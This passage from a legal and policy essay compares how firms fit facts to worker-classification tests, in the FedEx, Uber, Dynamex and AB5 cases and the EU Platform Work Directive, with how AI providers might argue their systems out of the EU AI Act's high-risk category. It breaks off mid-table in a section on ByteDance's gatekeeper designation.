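The formula applies only to a company that knows the right answer. Borrowing terms from the legal scholar Yuval Feldman, Davidov calls those who misclassify on purpose "calculative wrongdoers" and those who misread the law "erroneous wrongdoers". He also discusses employers who consider themselves good people. Vague tests probably suit these employers very well, because they can choose the cheaper label without feeling they are cheating.

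*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on honest difficulty in classifying systems under the AI Act. The researchers built a web tool that turns the Act's classification rules into a series of questions, and tested it with 78 practitioners at one company with more than 100,000 employees. They first watched 11 people classify real AI systems from their own work. The other 67 then used the tool alone and filled in a questionnaire.

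Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 named the question about whether EU product law requires a third-party assessment. Answering it can require knowing the scope and procedures of some 20 laws. In the first phase, participants also struggled with the term "safety component" and the definition of an AI system. Only half of those who gave feedback on that phase felt confident using the tool without help.

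Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, which don't give an error rate because people can get questions they find hard right and ones they find easy wrong. The participants also had definitions and worked examples, so someone at a small firm with only the legal text would probably find the questions harder. But the European Commission has since published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which may have made some questions easier.

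They observed that when the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and so often misclassified it. This mistake pushes a system towards a stricter category, so a company trying to save money would not make it on purpose.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, reviewed 106 systems under a draft of the Act. Its reviewers rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The text has changed a great deal since, so the percentages are out of date, but they give some idea of how many systems are hard to classify, even for specialists.

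Many businesses report finding the Act confusing. In a 2025 survey by the European Commission, 75% of respondents named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge. The 44 respondents had all pledged to follow parts of the Act early, so they are unlikely to be the businesses most eager to evade it. But they knew the Commission was considering changes to the Act, so they may have had a reason to overstate their confusion. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% reported uncertainty about the Act's scope and the rules that applied to them.

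Nobody has measured what share of wrong labels are honest mistakes, for workers or for AI. A skew towards the category that is cheaper for the firm is only weak evidence of cheating. Honest mistakes, unlike strategic ones, should sometimes cost the firm money, but firms correct expensive mistakes faster than profitable ones. Even entirely honest firms would therefore end up with too many labels in the cheaper category.

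### The cost of treating mistakes as fraud

Higher fines do little to correct a mistake that a company doesn't know it is making. A manufacturer that has misread "safety component" will not reconsider when the fine doubles, but it might after reading a good example. Higher fines can also frighten careful companies out of the market or into a more heavily regulated category where they don't belong. Both outcomes do harm, partly to the people who would have used the product.

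Punishing honest mistakes harshly also discourages companies from correcting them. Suppose the software company discovers an honest mistake after a year. If the authority punishes it as severely as fraud, reporting it costs F + C for certain, while keeping quiet costs p(F + C) on average. Because p is less than 1, keeping quiet is cheaper however large the fine is. If the authority waives the fine for companies that come forward, reporting the mistake costs only C and is the better choice if the chance of detection is high enough.

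Too much leniency can make misclassification profitable. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a wrongly exempted system orders the provider to bring it into compliance, and fines the provider if it misses the deadline. A provider that misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements faces a fine even if it meets the deadline. If the authority can't prove that purpose and the company complies in time, F may be zero. The condition for misclassifying then becomes C > pC, which holds whenever detection is less than certain. A calculating company would therefore spend money to look honest, for instance by buying a legal opinion that supports the label it wanted. The Section 530 safe harbour, which gives American tax relief to firms with a reasonable basis for their classification, has a similar weakness.

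The written assessment can help distinguish honest error from deliberate misclassification if the company wrote it before the first sale. If the company accurately described how the tool ranks applicants but wrongly argued that ranking is only preparatory, it probably made a mistake. A mistake is much less plausible if the company never mentioned the ranking.

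## Multi-factor tests and how firms fit facts to them

American law has no single definition of an employee, but it has two main tests. Under the common-law control test, which governs federal taxes and union rights, a worker's status depends on whether the firm has the right to direct how she works. Under the economic-reality test, which governs the federal minimum wage and overtime, it depends on whether she relies on the firm for her living or is in business for herself.

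Both tests weigh several factors, so a firm can read the list and write its contracts to match. FedEx's agreements with its delivery drivers are a well-documented example, because courts in different places read very similar terms and reached opposite conclusions about whether the drivers were employees.

### The control test

Courts first used the control test to decide when a business had to pay for harm done by someone working for it. A shop that tells its delivery driver how fast to go has some control over whether he hits someone, unlike a shop that hires a haulier and names only the destination. Morgan Lewis' *When Is An Individual An Independent Contractor And Not An Employee* (2000), a history by a law firm, traces the modern list of factors to 1933, when the American Law Institute summarised the case law. The list begins with the firm's control over the details of the work and also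 covers who supplies the tools, how much skill the job takes, whether the firm pays by time or by the job, and whether the work is part of the firm's regular business.

In 1987 the IRS drew up a longer list, of 20 factors, in Revenue Ruling 87-41. The ruling concerned technical specialists, but the IRS considers the same factors whenever it decides whether someone is an employee, according to *Determining Status as an Employee*, a law journal note on the ruling. The factors fall roughly into three groups.

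| Subject | Facts that point towards employment |
|---|---|
| How the work is done | The firm gives instructions and training, sets the hours and the order of tasks, asks for reports, provides the workplace, and requires the worker to do the job personally |
| Money | The firm pays by the hour, week or month, covers expenses, supplies tools, and hires any assistants; the worker has no significant investment, cannot make a profit or loss, works for one firm at a time and does not offer services to the public |
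| The relationship | The work is integrated into the firm's business, continues over time and takes up the worker's full time; the firm can dismiss the worker, and the worker can quit without liability |

The factors have no fixed weights, but Champlain College's *The IRS's 20 Factors used to Determine Employment Status* (2024) says that at least 11 must generally point to contractor status, because the burden of proof is on the taxpayer. That is probably a sensible precaution for a college, but it would make a poor legal test. A delivery company could reach 11 without giving up much control over the deliveries, through changes such as paying per parcel, making drivers buy their own scanners, and no longer asking for written reports.

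The IRS anticipated that firms would fit facts to its test. Its text, reproduced in the State of Michigan's *IRS 20 Factor Test on Employment Status*, calls for "special scrutiny" of formal arrangements designed to achieve a particular status. It also states that the importance of each factor depends on the occupation and the context.

### The economic-reality test

The control test is hard to apply to people who know their job better than their boss does. The American Law Institute's commentary gives the example of a full-time cook, who is an employee even if nobody tells her how to cook.

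In 1944 the Supreme Court departed from the control test in a case about newsboys who sold papers on the streets of Los Angeles. The publishers set the prices at which the newsboys bought and sold papers, decided where they worked and controlled their supply. The Court held that employee status under union law should depend on "underlying economic facts", because Congress had passed that law to protect people in the newsboys' position. Congress disagreed and in 1947 excluded independent contractors from union law, and the courts went back to the control test in union cases.

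That same year, the Court applied the economic approach to two other laws. *United States v. Silk*, a case about Social Security tax, involved two groups who worked for a coal company. The Court held that the men who unloaded coal from railway wagons were employees, even though they brought their own shovels and came when they liked, because they had nothing to sell except their labour. It held that the truckers who delivered the coal were contractors, since they owned their trucks, paid their own helpers and could haul for other customers. The Court listed control, opportunity for profit or loss, investment, permanence and skill as important considerations, but said that no single one was decisive and that the list was incomplete.

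*Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb*, a wage case, concerned men who boned meat in a slaughterhouse under a contract that treated them as independent. They owned their knives, and their pay depended on how much meat they boned. The Court found that they were employees because they did one step on a production line that the company ran. Congress restored the control test for Social Security in 1948, but the economic-reality test survived in wage law. The Labor Department's 2026 rule is a version of that test.

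A firm can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a delivery company lets a driver choose her route and starting time, but finds all the customers, sets the price of each delivery and could replace her at any time. Her status is arguable under the control test, but she looks much more like an employee under the economic-reality test, since she can earn more only by working longer.

### FedEx's drivers in two courts

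In 2006 drivers at two FedEx Home Delivery terminals in Wilmington, Massachusetts, voted to join a union, by 14 to 6 and 10 to 2. FedEx refused to bargain because it regarded them as contractors. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces federal union law, ruled that they were employees. In *FedEx Home Delivery v. NLRB* (2009), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that ruling and held by two votes to one that the drivers were contractors.

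The majority considered all the common-law factors but interpreted them in light of one, the drivers' "entrepreneurial opportunity for gain or loss". A driver could hire staff, take on several routes, or sell a route. More than a quarter had hired someone, and at least two had sold routes, for profits of $3,000 to nearly $16,000. The majority gave little weight to FedEx's rules on uniforms, grooming and van colours, which it attributed mainly to customers' demands.

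Judge Merrick Garland, dissenting in part in the D.C. Circuit (2009) decision, focused more on how the drivers had used these rights. Only three Wilmington drivers had more than one route, and none of the current drivers used their vans for another business. Since FedEx gave out routes free and could redraw them, he doubted that anyone could make much money selling one. But he agreed with FedEx that the Board should have let it present national figures on route sales, which might have shown that the opportunities were real.

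Five years later, about 2,300 full-time drivers in California won the opposite result in the Ninth Circuit's *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package System, Inc.* (2014). They claimed unpaid wages and expenses under state law, which made the right to control the work the main factor. FedEx specified the shade of white for their vans and the depth of the shelves inside. Managers who rode along with a driver were supposed to note whether he put his keys on the little finger of his non-writing hand. The contract set no working hours, but FedEx adjusted the drivers' workloads so that a day took 9.5 to 11 hours.

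The court then considered nine secondary factors. Five favoured the drivers, at least slightly: they had no distinct business of their own, FedEx supervised them closely, the job took little skill, it went on indefinitely, and delivering parcels was FedEx's core business. Three slightly favoured FedEx: it could not dismiss drivers at will, they supplied their own vans, and the contract described them as contractors. The method of payment was neutral. The judges asked whether anything on FedEx's side outweighed the evidence of control, instead of tallying the factors, and decided that nothing did.

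| Feature | D.C. Circuit, 2009 | Ninth Circuit, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on uniforms and vans | A response to customers' demands | Control over how drivers work |
| Hiring helpers and adding routes | Strong evidence of an independent business | Needs FedEx's approval, so it is consistent with employment |
| Handing a route to someone else | Drivers can sell without permission if the buyer is qualified | The replacement must be "acceptable to FedEx" |
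| Rights that go unused | The driver's unused rights count | FedEx's unused rights count |
| The contractor label | Evidence of what both sides intended | Slight evidence for FedEx, but not decisive |

The row on unused rights matters most for anyone drafting a contract. Both courts accepted that a right can count even if nobody uses it, but one looked at the drivers' rights and the other at the firm's. Under the first approach, a driver's unused right to run a business helps the firm, so the firm can easily improve its case by granting rights that few drivers have the time or money to use. Under the second, the firm's unused right to refuse consent counts against it, so the firm has to give up real power to improve its case.

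A case from Hartford, Connecticut, where drivers elected a union in 2007, offers a better comparison than these two cases, one of which concerned federal union law and the other California employment law. In 2014 the Labor Board accepted that the facts were "virtually identical" to those in Wilmington, but ruled that the Hartford drivers were employees anyway. It thought the court had given entrepreneurial opportunity too much weight in the Wilmington case. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *FedEx Home Delivery v. NLRB* (2017), saying of the two findings that "both cannot be right". The Board and the court were applying the same statute to the same company on practically the same facts, and they reached different answers because they weighted one factor differently.

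The NLRB has not settled on how much weight to give entrepreneurial opportunity either. In 2019 it overruled its own 2014 decision and gave the factor more weight again, and in 2023 it returned to the 2014 approach.

### Contract terms that match the test

California's control test is about who has the right to control "the manner and means of accomplishing the result desired". Under FedEx's agreement, the "manner and means" of reaching the parties' objectives were up to the driver, and nobody at FedEx had the authority to prescribe a driver's hours, breaks or route. Whoever wrote the agreement had very likely read the test.

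Other terms correspond to other factors. Drivers supplied their own vans, which fits the tools and investment factors. They could use the vans for other work if they covered the FedEx logo. This suggests a separate business, although a driver working ten-hour days would seldom have had the chance. Drivers could also decline to buy FedEx's package of uniforms, scanners and other equipment, but more than 99% bought it. They had to use the scanners, which were not readily available elsewhere.

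Some of the terms gave drivers some real protection. FedEx could end a contract early only on certain grounds, such as a breach by the driver, and a driver who objected could go to arbitration. These terms also counted slightly against employee status, because a right to dismiss at will is strong evidence of employment in California. A factor like this oddly rewards a firm for giving its workers more job security, because the firm can then use that security as a reason to deny them overtime.

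A firm that really wanted independent contractors would have used much the same words, so matching language does not prove bad faith. The gap between the contract and FedEx's own policies is stronger evidence. In an earlier case, which the Ninth Circuit discussed, a California trial judge called the same agreement "brilliantly drafted" and found that FedEx had close to absolute control over its drivers. Judge Stephen Trott, concurring in the 2014 decision, wrote that FedEx was not entitled to "write around" California labour law.

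FedEx's *Federal Court Issues Decision in Appeal of Three Contractor Cases*, its response to the ruling, says that the company had already "significantly strengthened" the agreement, and that since 2011 it had contracted only with incorporated businesses that treat their drivers as employees. This changed more than the agreement's wording, because those drivers should now get overtime and insurance from an employer. But that employer is usually small. FedEx counted more than 8,200 of these businesses in the United States and Canada, with over 32,500 people between them, or about four each, so a driver with a claim for unpaid wages might well prefer to have FedEx as the employer.

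### Uber and the written contract in Britain

In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court went further than the American courts in setting the contract aside. Uber's documents described its London drivers as running their own businesses and contracting directly with each passenger, with the company acting as their booking agent. Two drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, argued that they were "workers", a British category between employee and contractor that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

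The court agreed unanimously. Lord Leggatt reasoned that because these rights come from legislation, the court should start with what Parliament had meant to protect rather than with the written agreement. Parliament had intervened because people who depend on a company for work often cannot negotiate their terms. If the company's own terms determined who counted as a worker, the company could use its contracts to exempt itself from the law.

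The judges then looked at how the service operated. Uber set the fares and dictated the contract. It monitored how often drivers turned down trips and could log them out if they refused too many. It used passengers' ratings to manage drivers, and it kept communication between drivers and passengers to a minimum, which made it hard for drivers to build a clientele. Drivers could earn more only by working longer hours.

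This approach makes disclaimers nearly worthless, but a firm can still succeed by changing the facts. In 2023 the same court held that Deliveroo's riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights. One change Deliveroo made to its contract during the litigation let riders send almost anyone as a substitute. Few riders used this right, but the tribunal that heard the evidence found that it was genuine and that Deliveroo did not police it.

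### Similar arguments under the AI Act

An authority has to infer an AI system's intended purpose from several kinds of evidence, as with employee status. Yew and colleagues sort the arguments a company might make about its system into three tiers. In the first, the company claims that the Act does not apply. In the second, it claims an exemption, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but claims that its system belongs in a category with lighter duties. Four of the arguments closely resemble FedEx's.

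| Argument | What the provider would say | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal human reviewer | A person decides, and the software only advises | Hypothesised under the Act; legal scholars have described a similar route around American medical device rules |
| Narrow purpose | We never intended this use | Hypothesised |
| General-purpose label | This is a general model with many uses | Companies do sell AI that they call general-purpose to schools; avoiding high-risk duties as the motive is hypothesised |
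| Shifted role | Our customer is now the provider | Hypothesised under the Act; observed under data protection law |

The human reviewer raises the same problem as the Wilmington drivers' unused rights. A recruiter who uses the CV-ranking tool may have full authority to override it. If that authority is enough, as the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would suggest, the software company only has to provide an override button and mention it in the manual. Under Garland's approach, a regulator would check whether recruiters ever use the button. A low override rate would not settle the matter, because recruiters might agree with a good tool. Stronger evidence would be that they had 15 minutes for 400 applicants and never opened the lowest-ranked CVs.

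Some companies want this argument written into law. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed AI rules that would apply only when the AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. The proposal shows which factor a company in this business wants regulators to stress, but it isn't evidence of misclassification, because Workday is openly lobbying for a narrower category.

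A provider can save work by stating a narrow purpose, because it then has fewer uses to test and a customer who goes beyond that purpose is more likely to take on the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues therefore expect some providers to be "unimaginative" about what customers will do. Such providers would leave out uses that their customers are quite likely to adopt, whereas FedEx gave its drivers rights they rarely used.

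A developer can also claim that its product is broad enough to count as a general-purpose model, which would carry fewer duties. Yew and colleagues give the example of a system for grading students. It would normally be high-risk, but its maker could present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. The argument looks weak once there is a finished product, because a company that gives teachers an application with a login page and a grading function has supplied a system, whatever it calls the model underneath.

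There is a precedent in data protection law for shifting the provider role to a customer. The "controller" of personal data has heavier duties than a "processor" who handles it on the controller's behalf. When students wanted to know what happened to their data, Microsoft argued that their school was the controller and had to tell them. Customers can also try to avoid the provider role, which a deployer takes on if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A deployer might adapt the system through written instructions rather than further training, then argue that it has modified nothing. Yew and colleagues point out that the effect on the system's behaviour could be the same.

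### The Commission's draft answers

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification for consultation on 19 May 2026. Its basic answer to these arguments is to read all of the provider's materials together, including contracts and usage policies. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across those materials.

If a system's materials present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat its intended purpose as including those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A company could therefore be caught for failing to mention a high-risk use, as well as for advertising that contradicts its terms of service. The company that relaunched its CV-ranking tool as "document search for business", with a manual that never mentioned hiring, would probably still have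 a high-risk system. A general-purpose label could be worse for a provider than an honest description, because it might bring in high-risk uses the provider had never thought about.

The draft's weak point is that the Act distinguishes reasonably foreseeable misuse from intended purpose. A provider could object that the draft treats foreseeable uses as intended ones. The reply would be that a company that advertises a tool for any document has specified CVs too. That reply is persuasive for a tool sold as suitable for everything, but less so for one sold with a short list of named uses.

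Under the draft, authorities should also judge linked components as a whole, which would make it harder for firms to split a ranking tool into parts that each look harmless. The draft mostly repeats the Act's provisions on shifted roles, because the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

A provider can still satisfy the draft by clearly excluding hiring in every document and never promoting that use, even if it suspects that some customers will rank applicants anyway. The draft is also not binding. The Commission issued it for comment before adopting a final version, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

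### What a fixed list would miss

The best argument for keeping multi-factor tests, despite their contradictory rulings, is that a short list of easily checked facts can miss arrangements that nobody had thought of when the list was written. In 1989 the California Supreme Court considered the case of S.G. Borello & Sons, a grower whose crop was harvested by "sharefarmers" who chose their plots, set their own hours, brought their own tools, and signed agreements that called them independent contractors. A list based on fixed hours and company tools would have excluded them all. The court held that they were employees because the grower kept "all necessary control" over the harvest as a whole. It warned that a business cannot escape its duties by dividing production into small steps and disclaiming control over each.

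The case of Uber's drivers illustrates the same point with newer technology. No list of factors from the 1940s includes passenger ratings or an app that logs drivers out, but a court that could consider control and dependence in general easily recognized these features as ways of controlling drivers.

That flexibility makes cases slow and expensive to resolve. The California drivers sued FedEx in December 2005 over work that went back to 2000, and the appeals court ruled in August 2014. The Hartford drivers waited ten years after their vote to learn that they had no right to a union. Delays that long make a doubtful label more profitable, even for a firm that eventually loses.

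The AI Act combines the two approaches. Annex III is a fixed list of uses, but whether a system's intended purpose puts it on the list is open to argument. An authority can therefore disregard a misleading manual for a hiring tool, but it cannot add a dangerous new use to the list. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it does, a provider whose system has an unlisted use can describe its purpose honestly and still owe none of the high-risk duties.

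## Presumptions of coverage and the ABC test

When courts weigh many factors, a firm can win a doubtful case because the worker cannot prove enough. The ABC test reverses this. A worker is an employee unless the hiring firm proves all three of these conditions:

- **A:** she is free from the firm's control in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** her work is outside the usual course of the firm's business.
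- **C:** she customarily runs an independently established business of the same kind.

A firm that fails one condition of the ABC test cannot make up for it by meeting the other two. In the FedEx cases, by contrast, a driver's right to sell her route could offset the company's rules about her van.

### One driver and three conditions

Suppose the delivery company's driver uses her own van, chooses her hours and route, and can refuse jobs or work for competitors. The company finds the customers, sets the prices they pay, decides which jobs to offer her, and can end the contract on three days' notice. These are roughly the terms in the California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), which brought the ABC test into the state's wage law.

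Lawyers could argue about condition A for years, because the driver's freedom over her hours favours the company but its power to cut off her work favours her. A firm can also have control without supervising anyone. The court cited a Vermont clothing company whose knitters worked at home whenever they liked, using patterns and yarn the company supplied. Vermont's highest court held that the company had not shown that the knitters were free from its control.

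On condition C, the company would point out that she may deliver for anyone. The D.C. Circuit counted such rights in FedEx's favour even when drivers seldom used them. Under the ABC test, the company must show that she has actually gone into business for herself, not just that she is allowed to. Evidence could include a licence, advertising or customers of her own. A Massachusetts courier service lost on this condition because it had no evidence that its bicycle courier had his own clientele or advertised his services.

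Condition B is much quicker to decide. The company's business is delivering parcels, which is the work she does, so she is an employee regardless of how a court would have decided A and C.

The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) calls condition B "particularly difficult" for a business to satisfy. B depends on what the company does, so rewriting the drivers' contracts cannot help. The Dynamex drivers wanted to sue as a group, and the court held that B alone was enough to let them, since one ruling on the company's business would apply to them all. It added that judges may consider the conditions in any order and will often do best to start with B or C.

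A company can still satisfy prong B by changing its business. A furniture shop that stops delivering and leaves customers to book a courier has a good case that driving is no longer part of its usual business. A parcel company can't do this without leaving the parcel business, but it can hand its routes to smaller firms that employ the drivers, as FedEx did.

### From Dynamex to AB5

Dynamex treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it reclassified them as contractors to save money. Charles Lee drove for the company for 15 days and sued in April 2005, claiming that the drivers were doing the same work as before. In April 2018, 13 years after he sued, the California Supreme Court decided which test applied and that the drivers could sue as a class, but no court had yet decided whether Dynamex owed them anything.

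The Supreme Court of California objected to a multi-factor test in wage cases for two main reasons. Neither companies nor workers can tell in advance how a court will weigh the facts, and a company can split its workforce into groups and adjust each group's conditions to suit the factors. The court also said a worker's consent shouldn't matter, because if some drivers could give up the minimum wage, companies would hire them in place of drivers who needed it. A company that likes flexible hours can still offer them to employees.

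Versions of the ABC test differ, mostly in condition B. The New Jersey statute that the court discussed also lets a firm satisfy B by showing that the work takes place outside all of its places of business. A delivery company could at least try that argument, since its drivers spend the day on the road. California chose the stricter Massachusetts wording, which lacks this alternative, because so many employees now work from home.

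*Dynamex* applied only to California's wage orders, which set minimum pay, maximum hours and breaks. The lower court had kept the older multi-factor test for claims outside those orders, such as one about fuel costs. In September 2019 the state legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which extended the ABC test to the rest of the state's labour code and to unemployment insurance from January 2020.

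AB5 exempted some occupations from the start, including doctors, lawyers and accountants, and left them under the multi-factor test or other rules. Freelance writers could qualify for an exemption if they sold no more than 35 pieces a year to the same client. (Later amendments added many exemptions, and in November 2020 voters took app-based drivers out of the test through Proposition 22.)

### Why a "bright line" still needs judgment

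The ABC test removes most of the weighing, since nobody has to balance condition B against condition C. Although it is often called a bright line, it is less clear-cut than a numerical threshold because someone still has to decide what a firm's usual business is.

Some cases are easy. A shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak is not in the plumbing business, while a dressmaker whose seamstresses sew at home from its patterns is in the business of making dresses. Other cases are closer. A Connecticut court held that an art teacher worked in the usual course of a museum's business because the museum regularly ran and advertised classes. In Vermont, a general builder showed that historic restoration was outside its usual work because the job required equipment and expertise that the builder didn't have.

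The firm can influence this decision by how it describes itself. Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* notes that some courts treat a company's own definition of its business as evidence of what that business is. The highest court in Massachusetts did so in 2015, when Boston taxi drivers failed to win employee status from the companies that leased them cabs and relayed calls. A delivery platform might likewise describe itself as a software company that introduces drivers to customers, though that is hard to believe if it sets the prices and tracks every parcel. Relaunching a CV-ranking tool as "document search for business" is the same tactic. Condition B leaves less room for it because a court can check the description against the company's sources of revenue.

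### The European presumption for platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires every member state to create a presumption of employment for people who work through apps. The presumption applies when facts indicate "direction and control". The platform must then prove that the relationship is not employment under national law.

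The Directive's presumption is weaker than the ABC test in one important respect. A driver in Europe needs some evidence of control before the presumption helps her, whereas in California the company must prove that it doesn't control her. Control is the subject of condition A, which takes the longest to argue about. Other parts of the Directive make that evidence easier to get. A platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and how those systems allocate jobs and set pay. If the app offers fewer jobs to drivers who decline too many, she can ask for that rule in writing and use it as evidence in court.

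Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* describes how the directive's final text dropped a common EU-wide presumption, which every earlier draft had contained in some form. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have presumed employment when a platform met two of five criteria, such as capping pay or supervising work electronically. Under the final version, each member state uses its own concept of employment, so two drivers who use the same app on the same terms could be classified differently in different member states.

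The presumption also doesn't extend to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a state chooses to include them. A driver could therefore use it to win holiday pay, while the tax office would have to prove her status without it. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, it applies only to work from that date onwards. But an authority that suspects misclassification must start proceedings itself, so the driver doesn't always have to.

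### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The EUobserver article, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), adds that unions fear other governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, counted three countries, without Lithuania.

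| Progress by early December 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Directive in national law | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Some parts in place | Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden |
| Existing laws that give platform workers employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
| No published draft | Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark |

About ten more member states had finished consultations or published work plans, according to Haász. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the main provisions of the Czech draft act to take effect on 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that Germany's upper house asked the government for a bill in late September.

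A government that is late in putting a directive into national law may have to pay a fine. Simet and Bacciarelli mention the €34 million that the EU's top court imposed on Germany in 2025 for its delay over a whistleblower directive. Such a fine does little for a driver in Berlin, because directives bind governments and she generally can't rely on one against a private company until national law implements it.

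Passing the law is not enough either. Spain's 2021 Riders' Law already presumed that delivery riders were employees. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* reports that one delivery platform responded with operational changes that left its riders about as subordinate as before. Labour inspectors and even the company's middle managers knew this, yet a year after the law took effect nobody had penalised the company.

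### What happens to jobs

The main objection to a strict presumption is that firms may drop contractors instead of hiring them. In December 2019, for example, Vox Media announced that it would end its contracts with about 200 freelancers in California because of AB5 and hire around 20 employees.

The best-known estimates come from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. *Getting Worker Classification Right* (Palagashvili, 2026) summarises two studies that Palagashvili co-wrote. Both use difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places with a new law and in places without it. For example, if employment fell by 5% in California and by 1% elsewhere, the method would attribute four percentage points of California's fall to the law.

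| | AB5 study | Study of several states |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | California against states that kept a common-law test | States that adopted an ABC test against others |
| Self-employment | Down 10.5% | Down 6.43% |
| Traditional employment | No robust evidence of an increase | Down 4.73% |
| Total employment | Down 4.4% | Down 4.79% |

The AB5 figures cover only occupations that the law did not exempt. If the law had simply moved contractors onto payrolls, self-employment would have fallen, traditional employment would have risen, and total employment would have stayed about the same. Palagashvili concludes that some of the work disappeared. She argues that this happened because much contract work is too irregular or specialised to become a job, and because small firms could not afford to make every contractor an employee.

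These estimates are large enough to doubt, though some loss of contract work is plausible. In the AB5 study, the 10.5% fall in self-employment could account for the whole 4.4% fall in total employment only if about 42% of workers in those occupations had been self-employed (4.4 divided by 10.5). If the share was lower, many of the missing workers must have been employees, whose status AB5 didn't change. In the study of several states, most of the lost jobs would have to be employees' jobs. Palagashvili suggests that businesses that used both kinds of worker shrank, moved or closed. Some surely did, but the estimated fall of nearly 5% in total employment is close to the national fall in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and a rule about contractors seems unlikely to have had so large an effect.

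The method also assumes that, without AB5, California would have followed the same path as the comparison states. As Palagashvili acknowledges, the AB5 study found that they were not on parallel paths even before the law. The pandemic made the comparison weaker still, because it closed much of the economy about ten weeks after AB5 took effect, and California's restrictions were unusually long. The study is some evidence that AB5 did not create large numbers of new payroll jobs, but its estimate of how many jobs the law destroyed is much less reliable.

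The case that workers gain is based mostly on what misclassification costs them, not on measurements of what a new test does. Levine cites estimates that misclassification lowers an affected worker's earnings by tens of thousands of dollars a year and saves firms up to 30% on labour. The driver in the earlier example would gain less. As a contractor on $50,000, she pays about $7,065 in Social Security and Medicare tax. As an employee, she would earn $55,000 with overtime and pay about $4,208, leaving her roughly $7,900 better off before income tax and work expenses. If losing the work meant a year without income, she would still gain on average from becoming an employee as long as the risk of losing it was below about 15%. But that assumes the company hires the drivers it keeps as employees, and the AB5 study found no robust evidence that companies generally did.

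How much a presumption can achieve also depends on how many contractors are misclassified. Levine gives a range of 10% to 30% of the workforce. Palagashvili objects that this well-known figure is the share of employers that misclassify at least one worker, and that it often comes from audits of firms already under suspicion. She puts the share of workers at 1% to 4%, based on random or mostly random state audits. Her reading of the figure looks right, but even her lower range could mean that a large share of contractors are misclassified. If one worker in ten is a contractor, 1% to 4% of all workers could be as many as 10% to 40% of contractors.

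### Who has to prove what under Annex III

Annex III of the AI Act works like a presumption that a listed system is high-risk, but the provider can rebut it by declaring the system exempt, without having to persuade anyone first.

A delivery company in California doesn't need permission to issue a contractor agreement either. The ABC test applies once the driver goes to court, where every gap in the evidence counts against the company. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. Under Article 80, an authority that has "sufficient reason to consider" a declaration wrong carries out its own evaluation, but the Act doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof if the evidence is inconclusive. Courts in the EU usually interpret exceptions narrowly, so they might well expect the provider to justify its claim. But an authority would normally have to prove the infringement to fine the provider.

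This matters most when the company has poor records. Suppose the company with the CV-ranking tool says that recruiters treat the ranking as a rough index and read every application, but it has never logged which applications they open. If the company has to prove its exception, the tool counts as high-risk because there are no logs to support the claim. If the authority has to disprove the exception instead, the company benefits from the lack of logs and has a reason not to keep any.

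The Act's nearest equivalent to condition B is the override for profiling, which also lets an authority skip the hardest argument. But the override, like the presumption, applies only to listed uses, and a provider can still dispute whether its tool is intended for a listed use.

### Gatekeepers and ByteDance

EU law has a much heavier presumption for the largest online platforms. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 regulation on competition in digital markets, puts special duties on "gatekeepers", meaning companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three sets of thresholds:

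- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion, with the service available in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- user numbers at that level for three years.

A company that reaches the thresholds must report this to the European Commission, which then designates it. To avoid designation without going through a full market investigation, the company must present arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

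The European Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in September 2023. According to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper below the EU turnover threshold, and it qualified through its market value. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, refused ByteDance's request to suspend its duties during the case.

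The General Court (2024) then rejected the challenge itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024) sets out how the General Court dealt with ByteDance's main arguments.

| ByteDance's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
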